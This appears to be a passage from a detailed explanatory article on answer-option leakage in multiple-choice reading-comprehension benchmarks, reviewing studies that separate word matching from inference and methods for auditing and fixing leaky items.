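Answer-word deletion compares the first column with the last. In the bottom row, the score falls from 100% to 55%. A model that knew 40% of the answers would show the same drop whether it inferred all the rest or matched them. Only the two middle columns distinguish these two cases, and this comparison leaves them out.

With all four scores, the proportions are easy to recover. The share of items on which the model matches is

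(wording only − neither) / (100% − chance)

which in the bottom row is (77.5 − 55) / 75, or 30%. Putting "evidence only" in place of "wording only" gives the share on which it infers. This assumes that a model has just one way of solving each item. If it could solve some items by either route, "evidence only" plus "wording only" minus "neither" would come out higher than the score on the intact items, so the data would reveal the overlap.

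Writing the sentences is the difficult part. People would have to check that each paraphrase still supports the key and that each sentence in the wording-only version does not. For example, some readers might take "Marn is sold in the same shops as honey" as a faint hint at the key.

### Which versions have researchers tested?

The intact QASC facts contain both the evidence for the correct choice and its wording. Deleting the key removes both from most of the facts, and a prompt without facts has neither.

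Shuffled facts come close to preserving only the wording, but they still carry some of the evidence because a reader can often guess the original statement. Facts without their linking words have the same weakness.

The multi-document benchmark HotpotQA provides another partial case. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) gave LLaMA 2 13B questions with one of the necessary paragraphs missing. It scored 44.2 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words, compared with 68.7 on a similar set with every paragraph in place. A model can evidently get much of its score without all the necessary text. It may recall some answers from training and find others by choosing the only name or date of the right kind.

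Researchers have tested the "evidence only" version least. The nearest recent example is *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri, 2025), which tested whether models can tell if the second sentence in a pair follows from the first. A language model rewrote the metaphorical sentences in literal language, which usually reduced the wording that the pair shared. For instance, "Her mind is a steel trap" became a sentence about being sharp and having an excellent memory. Qwen2.5-72B lost between 0.8 and 7.5 points across five datasets.

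If that is how much accuracy a capable model loses without the overlap, most of its accuracy doesn't depend on shared words. The estimate is uncertain, though. Some rewrites changed the right answer, as when Chanel's "muse" became someone who worked as a model, so a few answers were wrongly counted as errors. Literal language may also be easier to understand, which would hide part of the loss. On one dataset, Fig-QA, the four smallest models improved. This also isn't a multiple-choice task in which one option stands out because the text contains it.

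So nobody seems to have tested all four cells for leaked multiple-choice items. But several researchers have made a related comparison by making the overlap favour a wrong answer.

### When the words point to a wrong answer

In the wording-only version, a model that matches words picks honey, and so does a model that already knows the answer. Moving the matching words to a distractor distinguishes the two, because the matching model should then be wrong.

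Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this with questions and paragraphs from SQuAD. A program changed a few words of each question and combined the altered question with a stock wrong answer to form a sentence. For example, the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" produced "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar, and the researchers added the sentence to the end of the paragraph. The added sentence shares many words with the question but doesn't answer it.

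The average score of 16 models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the four models that the researchers studied most closely were led astray, they took their answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People dropped only from 92.6 to 89.2 when they saw one such sentence chosen at random. (The models faced a harsher test, since the researchers kept whichever of several sentences hurt each model most. People lost 13 points under that procedure, much of it through ordinary mistakes.)

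Matching explains the pattern of errors well, but overlap with the question can't explain the whole drop. One model was more likely to keep its correct answer when the question also shared a four-word phrase with the original paragraph. This was true of 41.5% of the questions it still got right and 21.0% of those it now got wrong. The model seems to have favored whichever sentence, original or added, overlapped more with the question. However, Jia and Liang also added strings of common English words, chosen to lower scores the most but not drawn from the question, and these cut the average score of four models from 75.7 to 46.1.

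A test on QASC itself had a more dramatic result. In *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020) reasoned that making a wrong option even less plausible should not hurt a model's performance. They replaced the text of one wrong option with the question, and the supporting text for that option with ten copies of the question. For example, one of the options for "Differential heating of air can be harnessed for what?" would be that same question.

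The score of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT that had been trained on QASC, fell from 85.2% to 7.9%. Guessing among eight options would give 12.5%, so the model was systematically choosing the nonsense option. Its score also fell from 84.8% to 45.8% on the RACE exam questions and from 78.3% to 25.4% on a collection of science tests.

The QASC figure is good evidence that RoBERTa had learned to reward overlap between the question and everything else, but answer-option leakage concerns overlap between the key and the facts. The model was not given the gold facts. It scored each option separately, using the question, the option and sentences retrieved for that option. In training, the right option was presumably often the one for which these three texts shared the most words. Ten copies of the question raised that overlap far above anything in the model's training data.

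Shah and colleagues also found that much of the weakness came from the training. They retrained the model to judge each option as right or wrong on its own, and added examples with a missing or mismatched question, option or context, all marked wrong. Its QASC score on the altered items rose to 38.0%, while its ordinary score fell only from 85.2% to 82.6%. None of the added examples contained the repeated-question trick, so the model improved without training on it. Retraining was less successful for Jia and Liang. Their retrained model scored 70.4, up from 34.8, on sentences like those in its training, but only 39.2 when they changed the stock answers and moved the sentence to the start of the paragraph.

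In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) came closest to reversing answer-option leakage. The correct answer to a RACE question usually doesn't appear word for word in the passage. They replaced the three distractors with phrases copied from the passage, so that only the wrong options matched the text. In one item, the correct answer is that Everett wants Mr. Hanson to provide money for a skateboard park, and the new distractors include "build the ramps".

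They also made a version in which a language model wrote new distractors instead of copying them. This is a useful comparison, because any change of distractors might make a test harder:

| | Original | Newly written distractors | Copied distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 68.5% | 56.3% | 32.9% |
| XLNet | 79.9% | 64.7% | 44.0% |
| RoBERTa | 83.7% | 68.9% | 48.8% |
| ALBERT | 86.0% | 70.9% | 52.0% |

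Copied distractors lowered each model's score by about 20 points more than new ones did. People correctly answered 95.9% of a small sample of questions with copied distractors, so the questions were still fair. The researchers attribute the gap to reliance on text matching. Some of it may come from how they chose the phrases, because they used a model trained to find likely answers, which picked unusually tempting ones. Even so, four models in a real multiple-choice test did much worse when the wording favoured the wrong options.

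### Are newer models fooled in the same way?

All the models above had trained on thousands of items from the benchmark they were tested on or a similar one, so they could have learned that overlap is a good clue. Large language models that answer from a prompt seem to behave differently.

Bhuiya and colleagues tried an older attack on HotpotQA that adds paragraphs worded similarly to the question. The attack had worked well against trained models, but LLaMA 2 13B, which lost 15 points in the QASC deletion experiment, rose from 50.3 to 51.7. Mixtral stayed at 58.0, and LLaMA 2 70B rose slightly.

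They then wrote fake paragraphs that formed a complete chain of reasoning to a wrong answer. For example, one question is how many people fit in the arena where a hockey team played its home games. In the fake paragraphs, the team played its playoff games in a different arena, which seats 4,500. The fake paragraphs don't contradict the real ones. LLaMA 2 13B fell from 45.8 to 33.8 and GPT-3.5 from 77.2 to 52.7. GPT-4 lost 14 points in the hardest version, which had four fake paragraphs.

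Whether the fake paragraphs formed a chain should not affect a model that only matched strings. But LLaMA 2 13B lost 15.2 points when they were connected and 7.0 when they were not. The trained model in the comparison lost more from the unconnected paragraphs. GPT-3.5 was an exception among the language models, also losing slightly more from unconnected paragraphs. LLaMA's mistake is perhaps better described as careless inference, since it followed an argument but missed that "playoff" was not "home".

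The same 13B model ignored word overlap on HotpotQA but appeared to rely on answer words in QASC, which complicates reading the QASC result as matching. Differences between the tasks could explain this. HotpotQA has no answer options to search for, and the fake paragraphs repeated words from the question. In QASC, the options supply the search terms, and only one of them appears in the facts.

Overlap may also affect a model internally even when the final answer ignores it. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how models represent pairs of sentences that share most of their words but differ in meaning. Instruction tuning improved the representation of meaning in general but didn't necessarily remove the influence of shared words, and the resulting errors were most common in the middle layers. The experiments measured internal vectors, so they don't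 show how often a model picks a wrong option as a result.

The best recent evidence on choices between options comes from *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark has 959 questions with five options each, including "Insufficient information". An item might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. One misleading sentence truthfully gives the wage for 2016, which is among the wrong options and which the researchers call the lure. Another version of the sentence falsely gives the same figure for 2015. Both sentences contain the lure, but only the false one gives it as the answer to the question.

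The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions that each model had answered correctly without context. A model that only matched would choose the lure equally often after either sentence. On average, the models chose it in 29.3% of cases after the sentence about the wrong year, place or entity, and in 75.4% after the false sentence. Their choices therefore depended heavily on what the sentence stated, and the lure's presence alone can explain at most the 29.3%.

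One model, OLMo-2-13B, looks very much like a matcher, but the average obscures this. It chose the lure in 72.8% of cases after the inapplicable sentence and 76.7% after the false one. The other five models chose it in between 16% and 26% of cases after the inapplicable sentence and between 64% and 85% after the false one. Testing the model whose score is being interpreted may therefore be more useful than relying on evidence about models in general.

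Even the 29.3% probably overstates the effect of matching. Some of the correct answers counted as knowledge were lucky guesses. On a subset of 200 items, counting only answers that were right under three different orders of the options lowered the rate from 27.7% to 17.6%. Also, the 2016 wage is a sensible estimate of the 2015 wage for anyone unsure of the figure, so choosing it isn't blind matching.

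When the researchers supplied both the correct sentence and the inapplicable one, the models chose the lure in only 0.9% of cases and the right answer in 98.8%. Both options appeared in the context, so matching alone could not identify the answer, and the models read well enough to tell which option applied. They did worse when the correct sentence contradicted a false one, choosing the lure 38.1% of the time if the false sentence came first and 3.9% if it came second.

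Stronger models are still easy to distract, but tests of them don't show that matching is the cause. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added misleading text written to resemble each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score over 11 benchmarks fell by 38.3%. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, its score fell from 84.4% to 69.8%. But a random, unrelated document lowered the score to 72.0%, so the text's resemblance to the question did little extra harm on GPQA.

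In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) found sentences that, when added, switched 61% to 73% of models' correct answers to a particular wrong option. But their program could try up to 64 additions per question, and a single ordinary sentence caused this switch only 2% to 8% of the time. Neither study controlled how many words the added text shared with the options.

### Is it a mistake to prefer the option that the text mentions?

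A defender of the models could say that matching is often sensible, because people don't usually attach irrelevant facts to a question. If a test-taker assumes the facts are there to help, and only one option appears in them, that option is probably right.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument is. Suppose an item has eight options, the key appears in the facts 80% of the time, and each distractor appears 5% of the time. A test-taker who hasn't read the question sees that exactly one option appears in the facts. The odds that it is the key are 0.8 × 0.95 to 7 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 11 to 1, a probability of 92%. If the distractors appeared as often as the key, this observation would not help identify the key, and the probability would stay at one in eight.

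Matching is a good way to get the right answer on a leaky benchmark, so we shouldn't take it as a sign that a model can't infer, just as a person who can do long division may still copy an answer printed on the page.

The defence depends on the context being relevant, and models sometimes rely on context that isn't. Wang and colleagues asked their models separately whether each misleading sentence applied to the question. When a model had judged a sentence inapplicable, it still chose the lure in 20.3% of cases. Since the judgement and the answer came from different requests, the model may not have made the same judgement while answering. Telling the models to use only context that applied, and otherwise to abstain, cut the lure rate from 29.3% to 15.1%. Some of the preference for the mentioned option thus seems to be a default assumption about context that an instruction can change. However,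 the instruction also led the models to answer fewer questions correctly when the context was sound.

Whether a preference for mentioned options counts against a model depends on what the test is for. Shah and colleagues require a model to choose only answers that its context supports, but acknowledge that others might let it fall back on its own knowledge. For a system that answers from documents its users trust, favouring the options those documents mention may be right.

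QASC is meant to test whether a solver can combine two facts. Matching an answer option to the supporting text may be a rational strategy, but a model that does this hasn't combined the facts. If the strategy is rational, the benchmark's problem is worse, because better models may be quicker to adopt it.

The benchmark has a problem even without proof that any model matches. A program that only matches words, without reasoning, would do well on items where the key is the only option that appears in the facts, so a high score on those items can't show that a model reasons. LLaMA 2 13B's 90% supports the narrower claim that the model can usually choose the right option when given two relevant sentences, at least one of which often names the answer.

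## How can a benchmark be checked for leakage?

Leakage is a property of the items, so a short program can check a whole benchmark in seconds by comparing each item's options with its context, without using a language model. Running a model on altered prompts takes more compute, but it shows whether the model can use the matches the program finds.

### Counting the options that appear

For each item, a program can record whether the correct choice appears in the supporting text and whether each wrong choice does. If correct choices appear much more often than wrong ones, the benchmark probably leaks answers.

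Counting twice helps, once with the exact wording and once after stemming, which strips word endings so that "produces" and "producing" count as the same word. Stemming doesn't catch every match. The widely used Porter stemmer turns "producing" into "produc" but "production" into "product", so it would miss the match between those two words in QASC's wind item.

The result also depends on when an option of several words counts as present. Requiring the whole phrase would miss a key that is split between two facts, as in the caverns item. *MCTest* (Richardson, Burges and Renshaw, 2013) used a looser rule for part of its benchmark of children's stories with four-option questions. An answer counted as present if at least half of its content words, rounded down, appeared in the story in any form. (Half of one rounds down to zero, so anyone reusing the rule should require at least one word.) In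 the caverns item, this rule would find the key, but it would also count "oxygen in groundwater" and "magma in groundwater" as present because the text contains "groundwater", which would make the item look safer than it is.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, ran a count of this kind on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the first twelve tokens of each option. The questions have no supporting text, so this was not a test for answer-option leakage. The search found 58.0% of the keys and 43.8% of the distractors. Options of one or two tokens, such as the number 1095, were found 94.6% of the time, which inflated both rates, so very short options need a separate count.

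### The matcher baseline

The two rates are averages over all items, so they don't show how often the correct option overlaps with the text more than the distractors in the same item do. Pang and colleagues found that QuALITY's correct options were more likely than its incorrect ones to have all their words in the article. Their matcher still scored barely above chance, because distractors for the same question often had all their words in the article too.

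A *matcher baseline* measures this directly. It is the accuracy of a program that always picks the option with the highest overlap, where

overlap = (the option's word sequences that occur in the context) / (all the option's word sequences)

and a word sequence is one, two or three consecutive words. In the wind item, "electricity production" has three sequences: each word alone and the pair. Only "electricity" occurs in the facts in exactly that form, so the overlap is 1/3. "Transfer of electrons" has six sequences and shares only "of", which gives 1/6. "Reduce acidity of food" gets 1/9 and "erosion prevention" gets 0, so among these four options the program picks the key. Ignoring common words such as "of" would widen the gap.

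Ties are frequent, especially at zero. The fairest way to score them is to give the item 1/*k* of a point when *k* options tie for the highest overlap and the key is among them. Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) score ties this way in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*. Their program is similar, but it is for video benchmarks and compares the options with the question instead of the context.

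Suppose a benchmark has 100 four-option items, and every option is either fully present in the context or entirely absent:

| Options present in the context | Items | Points per item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key alone | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| All four | 20 | 1/4 | 5 |
| None | 20 | 1/4 | 5 |
| All items | 100 | | 70 |

The matcher scores 70%, compared with 25% for guessing. The key is present in 80% of items, and 20% of distractors are present. The same two rates could arise if, out of 100 items, the key appeared alone in 20 and with one distractor in 60, and no option appeared in the other 20. The matcher would then score 20 + 30 + 5 points, or 55%.

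Counting ties as wrong makes a leak look smaller. Ovcharov's program answered only when exactly one option occurred in the legislation. It answered 19.6% of items and got 65.1% of those right. Ovcharov counts all the other items as wrong and reports an accuracy of 12.8%, "still below chance". Guessing at random on those items would have raised the score to about 33%, so the published figure understates how good a clue the wording is.

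Breaking ties at random gives the right score on average but adds noise. The benchmark's website, *Machine Comprehension Test (MCTest)*, reports that this noise hid an improvement to one of its baselines until ties received partial credit.

### What the overlap measure misses

A benchmark can leak answers even if a matcher baseline scores near chance. If the context paraphrases the key and contains nothing like the distractors, a model that recognises synonyms can pick the key as easily as if the words were the same. *MCScript* (2018), a reading benchmark about everyday activities, partly addresses this with a baseline that averages the word vectors in each answer and each stretch of text, then picks the answer closest to any stretch.

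The measure also counts an option as present when the text mentions it only to rule it out. Suppose a fact reads "Marn is used for making quib, but never fenna, drosk or plim". All four options are present, so the matcher scores 25%, the same as guessing. A model could still find the correct answer by discarding every option after "never", without connecting marn to tovels.

Partial matches and unequal option lengths can also distort the scores. If overlap is divided by option length, a one-word distractor that happens to appear in the context scores 1 and beats a six-word key with five words in the context. Counting shared sequences without dividing by length, as Piercy and colleagues do, favours long options instead. If the two methods give very different scores, option length is probably responsible, and it helps to repeat the check on items whose options are about equally long. Ovcharov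 reran the search on the 8,024 items whose options all had at least three tokens. The program answered 25.9% of these items and was right on 66.4% of those it answered, so short options had not created the clue.

### MCTest's sliding window

Richardson and colleagues published an early matcher with MCTest. As *The Goldilocks Principle* (2015) explains, the matcher combines the question with each option and slides a window across the text one word at a time. At each position, it adds up the weights of the words in the window that also occur in the question or option. An option's score is its highest total, and the matcher picks the option with the highest score.

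*Unsupervised Multiple Choices Question Answering* (2020) gives rare words more weight. A word that occurs *n* times in the passage has a weight of log(1 + 1/*n*), so a word that occurs once counts about seven times as much as one that occurs ten times.

In one MCTest story, a turtle called James "went to the grocery store and pulled all the pudding off the shelves". A question asks what James pulled off the shelves, and the options are pudding, fries, food and splinters. All four appear in the story if we ignore word endings, so checking whether an option appears doesn't separate the correct one from the rest. But the window of text that best matches the question contains "grocery", "store" and "shelves", and "pudding" is the only option in it.

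The benchmark has an earlier set of 160 stories and a later one of 500. The website gives these corrected accuracies, which replace those in the paper:

| Baseline | 160 stories | 500 stories |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| Sliding window plus distance | 68.0% | 59.9% |

The second baseline also measures how far each question word is from the nearest answer word in the story, and gives higher scores to options with shorter distances. Both baselines do far better than the 25% expected from guessing. But they use the question, so much of their success may come from finding the sentence that most resembles it. A test of answer-option leakage alone should compare the options with the context and leave out the question.

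### Testing a model on incomplete items

A matcher shows what simple word overlap can achieve. A model can notice more, including synonyms and denials, so the next step is to remove parts of each item and test the model again:

| What the model sees | What a score well above chance points to |
|---|---|
| Question and options | Prior knowledge, or cues in the options |
| Options only | Cues in the options |
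| Context and options | Leakage, cues in the options, or distractors that the context shows to be false |
| Everything, with the context's words shuffled | Answers that don't require the original word order, or don't require the context |

Removing the question is the most direct test for leakage, because a model that can choose from the context and options alone doesn't need to know what the item asks. To exclude cues in the options, we can subtract the options-only score. Sugawara and colleagues ran all the necessary conditions with BERT on several benchmarks, including these three:

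| What BERT saw | ARC | MCTest | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 52.7% | 87.8% | 78.0% |
| Question and options | 40.3% | 32.5% | 61.7% |
| Context and options | 36.6% | 61.6% | 53.2% |
| Options only | 29.9% | 35.3% | 57.2% |
| Chance | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The story raised BERT's score on MCTest by 26 points, even though BERT had not seen the question. The gain was 7 points on ARC and zero on MultiRC. Matching probably explains part of the gain on MCTest, but BERT could also have picked the options that were true of the story. One way to tell is to run the matcher on the same items. If the items BERT gets right without the question are mostly ones the matcher also gets right, leakage is the more likely explanation.

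The higher the no-context baseline, the less the context can raise a model's score. Piercy and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash on EgoSchema, where the context is a video. The model scored 47.6% without the video and 80.6% with it, while chance is 20%. The best of five simple rules, such as picking the longest option, reached 29.7%, so the model was using more than these surface features when it answered without the video. Knowledge of what people usually do in such videos may have helped.

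Shuffling tests whether the model needs word order, but the result depends on which words are shuffled together. Shuffling all the words of a story together lowered BERT's score on MCTest by 41 points, while shuffling them only within each sentence lowered it by 17. BERT evidently relied on which words shared a sentence as well as on their order. With two short gold facts, it is therefore best to shuffle words only within each fact. Neither kind of shuffling would affect a matcher that looks only for single words.

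These tests are more informative when a model succeeds than when it fails. As Sugawara and colleagues point out, if even one model answers correctly without some part of an item, that part was not necessary. If the model fails, another model might still succeed. A model that succeeds with shuffled words isn't necessarily matching, so the four-cell design described earlier is needed to separate matching from inference.

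Some models favour a particular letter when they lack information, which can distort all these scores. With the question hidden, Llama 3.1 8B chose A on 92% of a large subset of Ovcharov's items. Its score of 29.2% made it seem to recognise some answers, but A was also correct more often than any other letter. Ovcharov's remedy is to show each item four times, with the correct option in a different position each time. If the model's choice of letter doesn't depend on what the options say, its four accuracies add up to 100%, so their average is exactly 25%.

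The other problem is a scoring program that rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. In one of Piercy and colleagues' tests without video, the benchmark's own scorer gave Gemini 17.3%, while a more tolerant one gave the same answers 50.8%. Most of the answers had the letter in parentheses, which the first scorer didn't accept. Researchers could easily mistake the low score for an effect of the missing video.

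Piercy and colleagues' "no question" condition hides the options as well as the question, leaving only the video and a request for a letter. It measures a preference for certain letters and can't detect leakage. Auditors should therefore report exactly what input the model received.

### Splitting accuracy by leakage

If a model has already been tested on a benchmark, we can also compare its accuracy on items where the correct answer is the only option that appears in the context with its accuracy on the rest. A model that relies on matching options to the context should do better on the first group.

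But questions whose answer appears in the story may also be easier for other reasons. They often ask for a stated detail, while the other questions may require the reader to work something out. Richardson and colleagues mention a question about how many candies a character ate, which a reader may have to answer by adding up smaller numbers. A model that adds badly would do worse on such questions even if it never matched strings.

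The no-context baseline can reveal some of this difference in difficulty. In these invented results, the model scores 20 points higher on the leaky items:

| | With context | Without context | Gain from context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key alone appears | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Other items | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

The same gap exists before the model sees the context, so the split isn't clear evidence of matching. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the first group had only 30 points left to gain and the second had 50. The no-context scores also don't measure how hard the inference is once the context is provided. A more convincing test would be to edit the distractors or context of the same items so that the key no longer stands out, then compare accuracy before and after.

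Ovcharov tried a related split on a pilot sample of up to 199 items, with the question hidden. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 43.3% when the key's wording occurred in the legislation and 34.7% when it did not. The other model, Claude Sonnet, scored lower when the wording occurred (36.6%) than when it did not (41.4%). By the usual formula, the margins of error on these differences are about 14 or 15 points, so the sample was large enough to detect only a very large effect. Ovcharov takes the result as evidence that the models judge which option is plausible and don't recognise quotations. The result fits that view but doesn't rule out a moderate effect of the wording.

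### What BenchMarker checks

BenchMarker, a tool by Balepur and colleagues, checks multiple-choice items for contamination, shortcuts and writing errors. To detect contamination, it searches Google for the question and its correct answer, and GPT-5 judges whether the item appears in the results. To detect shortcuts, three models try to answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. BenchMarker flags the item if they choose correctly but guess the wrong question. To find writing errors, language models check each item against 19 rules from education research, such as having one best answer and options of similar length.

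Balepur and colleagues compared these judgements with 8,042 human labels using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best scores were 0.44 for contamination and 0.61 for shortcuts. For writing errors, the best model reached 0.53 on benchmark items but only 0.33 on student exam questions. The flags are therefore useful for finding suspicious items and estimating how common a flaw is, but a person should check individual items before removing them.

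The audit covered up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. In TruthfulQA, 47% of the items were online. In HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, every item broke at least two writing rules. Ten models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. Leaving out the items with writing errors moved some models by two places in the ranking. Leaving out contaminated items or those with shortcuts didn't change the order. Badly written items may also be harder in other ways, so these results don't show that writing errors caused the lower scores.

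QASC's results show that a leaky benchmark can pass an options-only test. Without the question, the three models together chose the correct option on only 13% of QASC items, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. BenchMarker flagged 4% of the items for shortcuts. It also found at least two writing errors in 97% of all the items, but none of its writing rules concerns supporting text. The ten models averaged about 60% on QASC when given the question and options but no facts, which is a useful no-context baseline for more recent models than those in the deletion experiment.

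BenchMarker can't detect answer-option leakage because it checks items without their context. Its closest rule is that the correct answer must not repeat words from the question. An auditor could paste the context into the question, but the rule applies only to the correct answer. It would therefore flag a WikiHop item, where all the options appear in the documents, as well as a QASC item where only the correct answer does.

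The missing check would not be hard to add. BenchMarker runs on Inspect, an evaluation library from the UK AI Security Institute that lets researchers add their own scoring programs. They could include the context with each item and add the overlap measure as another score. The overlap measure would cost almost nothing to run, whereas BenchMarker's model-based checks cost an estimated 12 cents per QASC item with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 2 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

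## How can benchmark authors stop matching from working?

Benchmark authors who find a leak can reword the items, drop the worst ones or change how models give their answers. The main aim is to block selection, where a model picks an option because that option appears in the context. Lookup does less harm because the model still has to read the sentence it finds.

The item about wind and electricity shows what rewording can do. The options are still "electricity production", "erosion prevention", "transfer of electrons" and "reduce acidity of food", except in the last row, where they are ent2, ent5, ent8 and ent1. The right-hand column ignores common words such as "of":

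| Change | Facts | Options found in the facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Differential heating of air produces wind. Wind is used for producing electricity. | Only the key, in part |
| Every option mentioned | Differential heating of air produces wind. Wind is used for electricity production. Tree roots are used for erosion prevention. Copper wire is used for transfer of electrons. Baking soda is used to reduce acidity of food. | All four |
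| Key paraphrased | Differential heating of air produces wind. Wind turns the turbines that keep many homes lit. | None |
| Anonymous names | ent4 produces ent7. ent7 is used for producing ent2. | Only the key |

### Mentioning every option

When the facts mention every option once, a matcher finds four equally good candidates and scores 25%, the same as guessing. The options should also have similar roles in the text. In this example, each option is a use for a material or force. If the text mentioned the distractors only to rule them out, a model could still find the correct answer by elimination.

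A slightly more advanced program could solve this version by following repeated words. "Differential heating of air" links the question to the first fact, and "wind" links that fact to the second, which contains "electricity production". Authors can prevent this by linking a distractor to the bridge term, "wind", through a different relation. If "Wind makes erosion prevention harder" replaced the sentence about tree roots, "wind" would lead to two options, and a solver would have to use the meaning of each sentence to choose between them.

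When the supporting text mentions every option equally, simple matching can't identify the correct one, so the main risk is that the items become unfair or ambiguous. Someone has to write the extra sentences and check that none of them makes a distractor correct. The longer context also makes lookup more useful.

QASC is an easier source of extra sentences because most of its distractors come from other questions, which have gold facts of their own. A researcher could keep four of these borrowed distractors and add the gold facts that go with them, making a five-option item with ten facts in which nearly every option appears. However, Khot and colleagues borrowed from dissimilar questions, so the added facts would share few words with the item's own question, and a model could find the right pair of facts by checking which ones resemble it. Borrowing from more similar questions would prevent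 this but make a second correct answer more likely.

### Paraphrasing the key

In the paraphrased version, no option shares a content word with the facts. A matcher that ignores common words has to guess. A matcher that counts common words picks "transfer of electrons" because the first fact contains "of". The paraphrase also removes the exact match that lookup would use.

The facts still favor the key in meaning, because they mention turbines and lit homes but not erosion or food. A model that associates turbines with electricity could pick the key without seeing the question. The NoLiMa results on short texts suggest that large models may not need the literal word. Paraphrasing therefore works better when the facts mention all the options evenly, with the distractors paraphrased too.

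Paraphrases can also make an item depend on knowledge that the gold facts were supposed to supply. A reader of the new version has to know that turbines generate electricity. If a model fails, it may have lacked that knowledge rather than the ability to combine two facts. Testing the model on the new fact alone, with a question such as "What do turbines that keep homes lit produce?", would help show which it lacked.

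### Anonymous names

The anonymous version of the wind item leaks as much as the original, because ent2 is the only option that appears in the facts. Replacing names prevents a model from answering from prior knowledge, but it can still match the options against the text.

CNN/Daily Mail, the best-known benchmark to use this method, combined it with balanced options. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) describes the procedure. A program removes one name from a bullet point in the summary that accompanies a news article, and the model has to fill the gap. Software finds the expressions in the article that refer to the same person, place or thing, replaces them with a marker such as ent212, and reshuffles the marker numbers each time it loads the item.

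Replacing entity names with anonymous markers was meant to test reading instead of world knowledge. Without the markers, a program that had learned which words often occur together in the *Daily Mail* could guess "cancer" for the missing word in a sentence about a cure, whatever the article was about. A separate feature keeps the answer from standing out. As *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (2016) describes, the model chooses among all the entities in the passage, so every candidate appears there.

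Even when markers replace names, matching can still work on the surrounding words. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) prints an item about a television producer whom a presenter, ent212, had allegedly struck. The question is "producer _____ will not press charges against ent212, his lawyer says", and the answer is ent193. In the printed part of the article, ent193 occurs once, while ent212 and ent381 each occur twice, so picking the most frequent marker would fail. But ent193 is the only marker directly after "producer". A program that compares the words beside the gap with the words beside each marker would find the answer without working out who did what. *Attention-over-Attention Neural Networks for Reading Comprehension* (2016) reports that later research found the anonymisation less effective than expected.

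More recent evidence comes from research on privacy. Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested five models on eleven benchmarks before and after replacing names with a category and a number, so that London might become "location 1" throughout a text. These are the scores of the two models that lost the most on average:

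| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini, original | GPT-4o mini, anonymised | Qwen2.5-72B, original | Qwen2.5-72B, anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (answering from retrieved documents) | 80 | 32 | 82 | 38 |
| MuSR (long reasoning puzzles) | 70 | 70 | 75 | 73 |
| ARC (school science) | 62 | 64 | 95 | 91 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61 | 60 | 69 | 74 |

RGB was the only benchmark on which scores collapsed. Its items contain about 35 different names on average, compared with 9 in MuSR. But Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation across the benchmarks between the number of names and the drop in scores. They think RGB depends on knowing exactly which entities the documents discuss. Some of the drop may also come from models now having to answer with the right label. In a TruthfulQA example, the model invented a label that wasn't in the text. The RGB result is therefore weak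 evidence that the models had been matching familiar names.

Scores also depended on how names were replaced. On MuSR, GPT-4o mini scored 70 with numbered labels, 58 when "city" replaced every city name, and 52 when a blank replaced every name. Without distinct labels, a reader can't tell which person or place a sentence is about. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

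One item shows how anonymisation can create a new clue. A medical question described an infertile man with a history of lung infections and asked which class of proteins was affected. The software replaced three of the four options with product labels and left only option A, "Microtubule monomeric protein", readable. The model had previously chosen D but now leaned towards A, partly because it couldn't tell what the other options were. Deußer and colleagues count this as correct and call the improvement coincidental, but they also print C as the reference answer, so either the score or the printed reference is wrong. Either way, the model picked the only option it could read. Authors who replace names should therefore treat all of an item's options alike and read a sample of the results.

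Replacing names would hardly change QASC, because words like "wind" and "electricity" are not names. ARC's questions, which are similar, average fewer than one name each. Benchmark authors would instead need to replace ordinary nouns with invented ones, as in the facts about tovels and marn. The resulting items would no longer test science, and the unfamiliar strings may be harder to copy, as with Bamboogle's scrambled names.

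### Dropping the items that simple programs solve

Authors can also remove leaky items instead of rewording them. ARC is the classic example. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018) divided ARC's science questions into an Easy Set and a Challenge Set, which contains the questions that two simple programs both answered wrongly. One program searched for sentences that contained words from the question and an option, and the other measured how often those words occur together.

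These two programs score almost zero on the Challenge Set by design, so their scores don't show that it is hard. But none of the other programs tested did significantly better than guessing on it, though they generally scored between 55% and 65% on the Easy Set. A search program that used ARC's own collection of texts scored 20.3% on the Challenge Set and 62.6% on the Easy Set. The filter evidently worked against other programs of its time.

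But a question can pass this filter because the search found the wrong sentences. Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* that ARC's text collection often contains enough evidence to answer a question even when a simple search returns irrelevant sentences. If someone later puts the right sentence in the prompt, the item may leak its answer. Benchmark authors therefore have to run the filter on the context that models will see.

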